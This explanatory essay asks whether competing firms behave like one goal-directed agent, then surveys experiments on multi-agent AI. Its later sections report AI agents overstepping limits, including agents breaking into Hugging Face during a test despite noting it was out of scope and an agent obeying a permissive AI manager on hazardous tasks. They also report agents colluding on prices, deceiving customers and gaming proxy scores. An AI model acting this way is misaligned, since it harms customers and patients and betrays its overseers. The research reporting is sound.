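Finding a goal that fits a group's behaviour is too easy to be a useful test. A stone perfectly maximises a function that awards one point for doing whatever the stone does. If every outcome counts as equally good, any behaviour is optimal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove for their formal version of Dennett's intentional stance that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, though it may be trivial. A system usually has many such interpretations.

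So finding some function that the ten firms maximise does little to show that the group has a goal. The function also has to predict how the firms would respond if something changed, preferably better than a simpler description does.

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between the two stances into a calculation. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. It could be a device following a table of reactions, such as "turn left at a wall", or an agent heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. An observer first gives the two explanations equal odds, then updates them based on how well each predicts the moves. There are about a hundred trillion possible tables but only four goals, so a triangle that heads straight for the red balloon soon looks like an agent.

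In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A firm meets this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

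The answer can depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep operating as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, a staffing program that no longer learns may keep recommending layoffs after they stop saving money, but the firm that owns the program would replace it.

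### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it has a certain goal. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, so a perfect prediction scores 0. A random guess scores −0.69. A prediction based on the assumption that the mouse wants the cheese but sometimes makes mistakes scores −0.50 on average. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19, and a mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

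The measure depends heavily on what the supposed goal is about. A mouse that always moves in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own movements, but this is uninformative. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for goals about the results of actions, not the actions themselves. For the ten firms, that means looking at costs, profits or wages, because they trivially "maximise" automating exactly as much as they do.

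Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence of having that goal. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that a simulated agent had to reach. Its score for that goal fell, because many other behaviours would also have reached the area. The ten firms' low costs are similarly easy to reach. In the milder version of the layoff model, the average cost of a task exceeds its minimum by at most 0.005 of a wage at any automation rate between 60% and 80%. The low costs that competition produces are therefore weaker evidence of a goal than they first appear.

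Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and all three goals would lead to the same moves in a grid with one piece of cheese. They also imagine adding a second mouse. Each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects, and with many possible decisions the calculation becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a high score measures only how well a particular model fits a system.

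They are right that an observer has to choose which goals, results and changes to consider, but the resulting prediction can still be wrong, whoever makes it. The problem of the two mice is less serious in the layoff model because a firm's best automation rate doesn't depend on what its rivals do. The harder problem is that two different descriptions may both predict correctly.

### When one agent can stand in for many

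*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) extends these ideas to groups. Under its definition, a group is a collective agent if a model with a single goal-directed agent correctly predicts what the group does. The members need not share an intention or even know about each other. This requirement is much weaker than List and Pettit's, so a market could meet it even though it has no procedure for forming goals.

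We can test whether a one-agent model is a valid summary of a detailed model of the firms by making the same change in both and comparing the results. Suppose the price of AI falls. In the detailed model, we work out what each firm does and then summarise the outcome. In the one-agent model, we translate the price change into the single agent's terms and work out what that agent does. The summary is valid if both calculations give the same outcome for every change it is supposed to cover. Jørgensen and colleagues also require a *non-trivial* agent to behave differently in at least two situations, which excludes a supposed agent that doesn't care what happens.

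A valid summary can attribute to a group a goal that none of its members has. Many AI systems learn by combining an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately. Neither directly pursues the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove for a simple case that the pair behaves exactly like a single agent that does.

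Conversely, a shared goal isn't enough to make a group a collective agent. Suppose two partners each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if the partners have settled on 0, neither can do better by changing alone, so they may stay there. The one-agent model is therefore not a valid summary of their behavior, even though they want the same thing. It would be valid if each partner chose assuming the other would adapt.

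Banerjee and Wang's local service firms are in the same position. A single owner would keep the specialist teams, but separate firms may remain automated.

### Five countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues applied their method to five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, but suffer from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute. They also trained a neural network to translate the citizens' preferences into a single set of preferences for each country, and used those preferences to predict pollution as though each country were one person.

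The table compares the errors of those predictions with the errors from assuming that pollution doesn't change at all, for three voting rules:

| Voting rule | Error when assuming no change | Error when each country is one agent | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 1.25 | 0.06 | 95% |
| Median | 1.25 | 0.14 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.65 | 5.08 | None (9.3% larger) |

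Under VCG, citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments makes honesty their best strategy. The country then chooses the level of pollution that gives its citizens the largest total benefit. A country that maximises such a total necessarily behaves like one person, so the good result mainly confirms that the method works. The result for the median rule, which adopts the middle vote, is more informative, because Jørgensen and colleagues had no guarantee that a country using it would behave like one person.

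Under the last rule, a citizen picked at random decides for the whole country. The one-agent model does worse than assuming no change, because the country's apparent goal changes with every draw. The country isn't acting aimlessly, though, since anyone who knew which citizen had been picked could predict it perfectly from that citizen's preferences.

### What the ten firms maximise together

The same approach works for the ten firms. If they maximised joint profit, they would choose an automation rate of 35%, but they choose 66.5%, which is exactly the rate that maximises a slightly different quantity.

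A *potential function* is a single quantity defined for the whole group of players. Whenever one player changes a choice, the function rises or falls by as much as that player's payoff. Players who improve their own payoffs one at a time therefore raise the function, as though they were all trying to maximise it.

To find the potential function for the layoff model, start with one firm's profit. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' equations, a firm that automates a share α of its tasks changes its profit, averaged over all its tasks, by

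(s − ℓ/N)α − (k/2)α² − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of its rivals' automation rates).

Here s is the saving on a task, ℓ is the spending lost when a firm automates one, k sets the cost of integration and N is the number of firms. The firm's own choice can't affect the last term, so that term has no influence on its incentives. If we leave it out and add up the rest for all the firms, we get

P = the sum over all firms of (s − ℓ/N)α − (k/2)α².

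When one firm changes its rate, only that firm's part of P changes, and it changes by exactly as much as the firm's profit. So P is a potential function. Adding up the firms' profits with the last term included gives their joint profit instead:

J = the sum over all firms of (s − ℓ)α − (k/2)α².

The two formulas differ only in that J has ℓ where P has ℓ/N. The ten-firm market therefore behaves like a single agent that sets every firm's automation rate but counts only a tenth of the lost spending.

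In the milder version (s = 0.7, ℓ = 0.35, k = 1), suppose all ten firms have agreed to automate 35% of their tasks, and one breaks the agreement by automating 66.5%. That firm gains about 0.05 of a wage per task, and P rises by the same amount. Its nine rivals lose about 0.10 between them, so J falls by about 0.05. Each further firm that breaks the agreement has the same effect. Once all ten have broken it, P is at its maximum and the firms have lost most of their joint profit.

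No firm has P as its aim. The imaginary agent wants every firm to automate 66.5% of its tasks, while each real firm would like its rivals to automate nothing, because their layoffs reduce its sales and bring it no benefit.

P also shows how the as-if goal of low cost depends on competition. With one firm, P equals joint profit. As the number of firms grows, ℓ/N shrinks towards zero and P approaches the amount that firms save on production. A market with very many firms therefore behaves as though it were minimising costs.

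An observer could test whether real firms were maximising P or J by measuring how they respond to a cut in unemployment benefits. If laid-off workers recovered 10% of their pay instead of 30%, ℓ would rise from 0.35 to 0.45. Competing firms would reduce automation by only one percentage point, from 66.5% to 65.5%, while a manager maximising their joint profit would cut it from 35% to 25%. A tax of 10% of a wage on each automated task would not distinguish the two, because it would reduce automation by ten percentage points in either case.

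### What happens when one firm holds back

One test for a group goal is whether the other members compensate when one stops contributing. If a nurse calls in sick, the other nurses on the ward usually cover the shift, because the patients still need care. If a court forbids one of the ten firms to automate, the other nine keep their automation at 66.5%, and the sector's average drops to about 60%. The nine don't automate more to make up the difference, which shows that the market isn't aiming at a fixed amount of automation.

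But the test can't show that the market has no goal, because even a manager running all ten firms for joint profit wouldn't compensate. In this model, the benefit of automating a task in one firm doesn't depend on how much the other firms have automated, so the manager would leave the other nine at 35%. For the same reason, an agent that maximised P would leave them at 66.5%.

A market can also make up for most of a lost firm's output without anyone caring about total output. In the economist Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose each unit costs $1 to make and the price in dollars is 12 minus total output. Ten firms will each produce one unit. If one closes, the price rises, and the other nine will each find it profitable to raise their output to 1.1. Total output will fall only from 10 to 9.9, because the remaining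 firms replace nine tenths of the missing unit while considering only their own profits.

This market also has a potential function, which *A Gibbsian approach to potential game theory* compares with the potential function for colluding firms, their joint profit. In the example, a cartel would produce 5.5 units in total whether or not one of its members closed. Compensation therefore depends partly on how the members' choices interact, and an observer has to know how they interact before treating compensation as a sign of a shared goal.

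### Can the market's goal be ruled out?

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial collective agent under certain conditions. The two main conditions are that each member's decision rule stays the same whatever else in the model changes, and that the summary doesn't merge situations that the members' rules treat differently.

The second condition guards against a misleading summary. Suppose every firm has a fixed rule to hire during a flood and dismiss staff during a strike. If the summary grouped both events as "disruptions", the market would seem to change its response to disruptions as strikes became more common, even though no firm had changed its rule.

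We can't use the proposition to determine whether the market in the layoff model is a collective agent, because the model doesn't meet the first condition. Each firm's best automation rate is independent of its rivals' rates, but the condition requires much more than that. The firms would automate less if the government taxed automation and more if AI became cheaper, so their decision rules do respond to changes.

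The ten-firm market seems to pass Jørgensen and colleagues' test, even though the firms share no goal. For any change in wages, taxes or the price of AI, an agent that maximises P chooses the same automation rates as the ten firms, and its behaviour varies with the situation. The two partners fail the test, although they do share a goal.

The proposition might apply if the firms handed their decisions to programs that nobody updated. A program with a fixed rule can still recommend more layoffs when wages rise, because the wage is one of its inputs. But it won't respond to a new tax that isn't one of its inputs. If managers notice the tax and replace the program, the firm is adapting again. As with the thermostat, the answer depends on whether the people who choose the software are part of the system.

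### One aim or ten?

Two descriptions now fit the firms' automation rates equally well. In one, ten firms each maximise their own profit, and in the other, a single agent maximises P. McGregor and colleagues see allowing several interpretations of the same system as a strength of their approach, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to know whether the market really has a purpose.

The description with ten firms is preferable partly because it explains where P comes from. If the ten firms merged into five of equal size, each would bear a fifth of the lost sales, and the automation rate would fall to 63%. To describe the same change with a single agent, we would have to change its goal so that it counted a fifth of the lost spending instead of a tenth. We could write the number of firms into the goal, but we would know to do so only because we had already worked out how the separate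 firms behave.

The single agent is even stranger when firms differ in size. A firm with 40% of the sector's sales takes into account 40% of the spending that its layoffs destroy, while a firm with 10% takes into account only 10%. A potential function still exists, but an agent that maximised it would care four times as much about a lost dollar when the larger firm caused the loss. That weighting makes sense for two firms that each look after their own sales, but it would be odd for anyone concerned about total sales.

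### What an oligopoly maximises

In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, the economist Margaret Slade (1994) worked out the conditions under which the competing firms in an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, behave like a single agent maximising a "fictitious" objective. That objective need not be profit, which a monopolist maximises, or social welfare, which a perfectly competitive market acts as if it were maximising in standard theory. Her work helped give rise to the general theory of potential functions.

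Not every group of firms has such an objective. Suppose a small firm wants to use the same technology as the market leader, and the leader wants to use a different one. If both use people, the leader switches to AI. The small firm follows, so the leader goes back to people, and then the small firm does too. Each move benefits the firm that makes it, so a potential function would have to rise with each of the four moves. But the firms are now back where they started, where the function must have its original value, so no potential function exists for these firms.

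Slade also found that an equilibrium is generally unstable if it isn't a maximum of the fictitious objective, so a small disturbance is likely to push the firms away from it. This gives some reason to expect markets with such an objective to settle at a maximum, though not necessarily the highest one, as the example of the two partners who stay at 0 shows.

A single objective is harder to find when firms can react to each other over time. *What does a dynamic oligopoly maximize?* (Rincón-Zapatero, 2024) studies firms that extract a resource such as oil and adjust their plans as it runs out. If the firms are identical, an imaginary monopolist can always reproduce their behaviour. But this monopolist may need different preferences from the real firms, and its resource may have to run down differently from theirs. If there are two firms and each affects the other differently, sometimes no single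 agent can reproduce their behaviour.

The layoff model is therefore a favourable case for treating a market as one agent, because its firms choose only once and no firm's choice changes another's incentives. In a real industry, firms watch each other for years, and an AI system that increases output can take customers from rivals, so it would be more surprising if a single goal predicted all the firms' choices.

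### Why consumers rarely act like one person

Economists who model a whole economy often assume that all its consumers together behave like one *representative individual*. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that this assumption has little justification. They asked what must be true of a group's total demand if its members are textbook consumers, who have consistent preferences and spend within their means.

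As Kirman (1992) explains in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, only three properties carry over from each consumer to the group: small changes in prices cause only small changes in demand, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter. Debreu showed that practically any pattern of demand with these properties could come from some group of textbook consumers.

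A group of perfectly consistent people may buy one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, and later buy the second when it could have afforded the first, which a textbook consumer never does. The group's economy may also have several equilibria, or an equilibrium that it doesn't return to after a disturbance.

A group of consumers may not behave like a single consumer, because its spending depends on how income is distributed. If money moves from clerks to shareholders, a town may buy fewer groceries and more yachts, even if prices, total income and everyone's tastes stay the same. A single consumer facing the same prices with the same income would have no reason to buy anything different. In the layoff model, this kind of shift in spending causes the harm, and a representative consumer who received both wages and profits would hide it.

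The exceptions are narrow. A representative individual exists if everyone has the same tastes and divides income between goods in the same proportions whether rich or poor. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative with the same kind of preferences as the population requires, among other things, that people value each extra unit of a good as much as the last, which few people do.

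These results show that we can't infer that a group will behave in an orderly way just because each person in it is consistent. They don't prove that actual markets are chaotic. Kirman suggests that differences between people may make their total demand more regular, and he recommends studying how people interact instead of modelling them as one person.

### An agent that prefers what everyone else dislikes

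Even when a representative individual correctly predicts a group's choices, it can prefer a situation that everyone in the group likes less. Kirman describes an example by the economist Michael Jerison with two consumers and two combinations of prices and income. The representative's purchases equal the two consumers' total purchases, but it prefers the first combination while both consumers prefer the second.

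The layoff model contains a similar reversal. The table compares two automation rates in the milder version, with all amounts in fractions of a wage per task, relative to no automation:

| | All firms automate 35% | All firms automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's profit | +0.061 | +0.012 |
| Workers' income | −0.245 | −0.466 |
| The imaginary agent's score (P per firm) | +0.172 | +0.221 |

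The agent that correctly predicts the firms' behaviour prefers the higher rate, even though that rate is worse for every firm and for workers. Anyone who used P to measure what the market's members want would wrongly conclude that they want the higher rate.

This difference also gives a way to tell the two descriptions apart. Suppose a government offers the firms a vote on a binding rule that no firm may automate more than 35% of its tasks. An agent that maximised P would vote against it, while ten firms that each wanted profit and understood how layoffs reduce sales would all vote for it. Real firms might still oppose the rule because they distrusted the regulator or expected to outgrow their rivals, so opposition wouldn't prove that the market had a goal of its own. But if they supported the rule, the single-agent description would be wrong about what they wanted, even though it had predicted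 every firm's automation rate.

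## Whether aligned AI agents add up to an aligned organisation or market

In the layoff model, the firms automate too much even if every AI program does exactly what its operator wants. Researchers have also run experiments with working AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to test whether agents that behave well alone can produce bad results together. Some experiments put the agents on one team with a shared goal. Others have agents set prices for rival firms without communicating, or let customers choose between agents. Harm arises differently in each setting, so a result from one doesn't carry over to the others.

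### Teams that share a goal

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same language model. Ten of the tasks were to write a consultant's proposal, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies, including a lender accused of discriminating against borrowers. The other two tasks were to write a program that recommends news articles and a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

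Another language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics grade measured how well a proposal fitted the principles that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business value, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused the job more often and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Among proposals that did the job, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out, and they also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams.

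Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two likely causes. One is that a manager splits the job into narrow sub-tasks. An agent that only has to produce financial projections doesn't consider whether the plan is fair or legal, whereas a single agent works on the whole problem. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams relied on the predictions alone in 37 of 50 runs.

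The other cause is that agents ignored objections or failed to raise them. Some agents in the consulting teams emailed colleagues about ethical problems, but the colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, an agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The second agent approved it, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. The shape of the team made little difference across 90 randomly generated teams of 3 to 16 agents.

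But the ethics gap depends heavily on the model. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly closed in two of the three types of task, because the new model improved teams far more than single agents. With scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task, both scores rose by about 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.142.

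Shen and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI and found no consistent gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or to format them correctly, so their teams did worse than single agents even at business. The researchers then graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published principles and found differences in only some scenarios. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), however, found that GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of a set of hazardous tasks when working alone and 61.2% when taking orders from a more permissive AI manager.

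### Newer models and what helps

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used Opus 4.1 and four newer Claude models to test whether better models will solve the problem, as the results for Opus 4.5 might suggest. In their version of the sepsis task, the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 have sepsis. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents knew about both goals and had to choose between them.

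Teams of one manager and eight programmers usually made the less safe choice. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves alone, or even from how the same team behaves on a different task.

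Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term psychologists use when bystanders each assume that someone else will help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harmful results. When they did see harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's problem. Because each agent stayed within its assigned task, nobody was in charge of the patients' safety. Staying within a task is often good behaviour, though, since an agent that makes changes without restriction can also be dangerous.

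Having agents review each other's work, or giving them a group chat, didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole program and make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. Thompson gave similar advice for human organisations. Großmann is right that alignment doesn't generally carry over from individuals to groups. A team's manager can still do something about it, but ten rival firms have no manager.

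Agents can also join in harm that they have recognised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Großmann, drawing on an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, quotes one agent that noted the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". If an employee had written this, it would be good evidence in court that the employee acted knowingly.

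### Rivals that set prices

In pricing experiments, the agents have no shared goal. Each works for a different firm and can't send messages to the others. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to charge high prices through long trial and error. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models do so quickly and without that training.

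In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not suggest that it cooperate with its rival. They ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One set repeated that profit came first, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. The set that stressed profit led to higher prices and a combined profit close to a monopolist's. The main results also held with GPT-5.2.

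The agents wrote down plans between rounds, some of which mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more than it had the first time.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested the cheapest models from four companies in a market with four sellers. Each seller has a strong incentive to undercut the others. If all four charge the monopoly price of about 2.05, each earns 0.20, but one that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each. Even so, when all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopolist could make over competing firms. Gemini sellers captured 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices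 drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

Mixing models from different companies didn't by itself reduce collusion. Gemini sellers tended to hold the highest price in mixed markets, but Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and earned more. This complicates any rule for blaming the firm that raised its price, because its rivals may have profited more.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between agents weaken collusion, although a difference in model size has little effect on its own. It also finds that when agents were instructed to avoid tacit collusion, without being told how, prices fell to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production. An operator who knows this and leaves that instruction out has less excuse for the high prices that follow.

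### Are the agents colluding?

The answer depends partly on what "collusion" means. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition, under which learning algorithms collude if they produce prices above the competitive level without anyone having designed them to. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a narrower definition common in economics, under which firms collude only if they would punish a rival that cut its price, making the cut unprofitable.

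A threat that works is never carried out, so an observer can't detect it from prices alone. Tran and Yu therefore copy a running market and force one seller in the copy to cut its price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. If its rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the cut in full. A seller maximizing only its current profit would also match part of the cut, so they count only a response larger than that as punishment.

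Of the models prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a seller maximising its current profit would have followed only about 37% of it. But only two of GPT-5.2's eight markets reached prices like a cartel's. What the models wrote was a poor guide to what they did. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and other models did so in up to 16% of theirs without ever retaliating.

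In a second experiment, Tran and Yu trained small models against rivals that followed fixed rules. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, since the rival would copy any cut. Models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts. When each kind played against a copy of itself, both earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Only the second kind made a 10% price cut unprofitable, and it did so in four of nine training runs. Two markets can therefore have the same prices and profits even though only one has a working cartel.

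These findings weaken one piece of evidence in Fish and colleagues' study, that an agent tended to lower its price after its rival did. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that considered only the current round and so had no reason to punish its rival. The plan-replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that concern about price wars raises prices, although an agent can be concerned about a price war without being willing to start one.

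Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that collusion of this kind comes from agents achieving the goals they were given, not from a fault in any individual agent. That is correct if the goal is the operator's profit, but the same agents fail if their goal includes respecting competition law or customers' interests.

High prices are also nearly the opposite of the layoff model's outcome. The pricing agents hold back from competing, which benefits their owners, while the ten firms can't hold back from automating even though they would gain if they did. One likely reason is that a seller sees its rivals' prices in every round and can respond in the next, whereas automation is harder to observe and reverse. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect AI advisers to restrain layoffs.

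### Sellers that customers choose

When customers choose based on what sellers tell them, a seller can win business without a better product or a lower price. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after the pattern in Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over an audience. For each product, a model wrote competing pitches, and another language model played 20 customers who picked their favourite. One method trained the model only on the winning pitches. The other also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

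This is selection of the kind Alchian described, but it acts on texts instead of firms. The instructions told the models to be truthful, yet a false claim could still spread if customers liked it. The table shows the results for sales, where an even contest with the untrained model would give a win rate of 50%:

| Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
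|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, trained on comments too | 50.5% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on comments too | 55.9% | 2.60% |

El and Zou summarise this as a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different versions of Llama, and the 14% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches. Qwen became more deceptive while selling hardly any more, so its deception can't have been a side effect of selling more. Harmful content nevertheless increased in 18 of 20 comparisons across the three kinds of writing. The largest increase was in false claims in Qwen's social media posts, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The two exceptions were for Llama's posts, which became more accurate.

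When human shoppers compared Llama's pitches from before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 56.2% of 925 choices. Training therefore worked on people as well as on simulated customers, though the comparison doesn't show that deception persuaded them.

Sellers can also start to mislead buyers without any training. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets from real programs that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. AI sellers wrote the programs' descriptions, and AI buyers with questions to answer used those descriptions to choose a program. The sellers' only instruction was to get their program chosen more often. With each of the five models tested, sellers began to claim that their programs supplied data that the programs mostly didn't supply.

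With four of the models, sellers exaggerated only mildly and buyers still found programs that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Amazon description made 4.7 claims that contradicted the seller's own evidence, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. Sellers copied one another until the descriptions looked alike, and buyers started choosing by position in the list. The share of questions that buyers got answered fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than the 28% they would have got by choosing at random.

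Every question led to exactly one choice, so the sellers as a group gained nothing. Their exaggerations moved business from one seller to another, much as extra output does in the layoff model, and harmed buyers. These buyers had less protection than real ones because they couldn't see prices, reviews or vendors' names.

Other simulations suggest that pressure makes sellers less honest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), AI merchants rarely invented product features when they sold something distinctive, but did so far more often when many merchants offered the same product. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li and Acquisti (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that used 13 models to run rival vending businesses, and classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. Running low on stock raised the odds of such an email by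 58%, and receiving one raised the odds of a misaligned reply by 65%.

Better market rules can reduce deception, but competition may weaken their effect. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested a system that combined seller reputations with warrants. The system nearly eliminated deception by sellers facing higher fees or debts, but was much less effective during a price war.

### Whether markets discipline misaligned agents

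The agents in most of these markets served their owners, at someone else's expense. Pinter models agents that also shortchange their owners. Each agent values its firm's profit, but it also values a "proxy score", such as credit for passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. It keeps diverting computing capacity to the proxy task until

m × (the profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

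Here b is the capacity already diverted, ψ is the weight that the agent gives to the proxy score, and b₀ is a constant. The right-hand side is what one more diverted unit adds to the score. Diversion also makes an economy-wide loss more likely, and m is the share of profit that owners can expect to keep given that risk.

Price changes partly limit how much capacity the agents divert. If they all divert more, staff have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer staff and wages fall. Scarcer AI and cheaper labour make each remaining unit of useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents a reason to leave it in production. This restraint works partly by lowering workers' wages. It also depends on AI and staff being more productive together, whereas in the layoff model AI takes over the staff's work.

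The risk of a shared loss has the opposite effect. It reduces expected profit but not the proxy score, so an agent finds useful work less attractive when it expects other agents to divert a lot of capacity. The same economy can then settle into very different states. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, agents divert either about 3% of capacity or about 87%, and the chance of a loss that destroys 99% of output is about 14% in the first case and 99% in the second.

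Pinter chose those numbers to show what is possible. Pinter also asked leading AI models for more realistic values, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because the answers are guesses from the kind of system that Pinter's model describes.

As in the layoff model, each firm ignores the part of the risk that falls on others. In an economy with one sector, firms therefore buy too much AI capacity, and people would be better off if every firm cut back slightly. This does not always hold with two sectors. In one example, more AI in one sector makes the other sector's product relatively scarce and expensive, which draws that sector's agents back to useful work. A small charge on AI capacity then helps in one sector and does harm in the other.

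Owners can also pay to check what their agents do. If all firms check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Pinter finds that firms can avoid this problem by moving a little money from buying AI to checking it, if they do so together.

### Intent, incentives and real markets

The team experiments give the best evidence of intent, because researchers can read whether an agent noticed a harm and what it did next. They mostly found that agents neglected the harm, and sometimes that agents knew about it. Among the pricing agents, only a forced price cut can distinguish a seller with a policy of punishing rivals from one that merely charges high prices. By that test, GPT-5.2 comes closest to having such a policy. None of these results show what a firm's managers intended, which depends on what they knew when they chose the model and wrote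 its instructions.

The experiments with competing sellers are mainly about incentives, since dishonesty rose with the number of direct rivals or a shortage of stock, but the result also depended on the AI model. Under the same one-sentence instruction, some models exaggerated slightly and another ruined the market for buyers. In the layoff model, any firm that maximises its own profit makes the same choice, so replacing one obedient AI system with another doesn't change the outcome. In a market for information, the choice of AI model can matter a great deal, and developers can test a model for honesty before they sell it.

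Evidence from real markets is limited to prices. Lee describes a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors, where profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Neither finding proves that the software was punishing price cuts. Lee also cites work showing that prices can rise for every seller when some can change theirs faster than others.

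The petrol study would be a good model for research on layoffs. Researchers could compare towns where only one large employer adopted AI with similar towns where all the large employers did, and see whether local sales fell only in the second group.

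## What the layoffs of 2023 to 2026 show about harm and motive

US employers have been naming AI as a reason for layoffs since 2023, so we can check whether a shared harm is under way and whether firms cut jobs for the reasons they announce. Arguments about intent often take both for granted. There is little sign so far of a slump across the economy, and the announced reasons are unreliable.

### Counting AI layoffs

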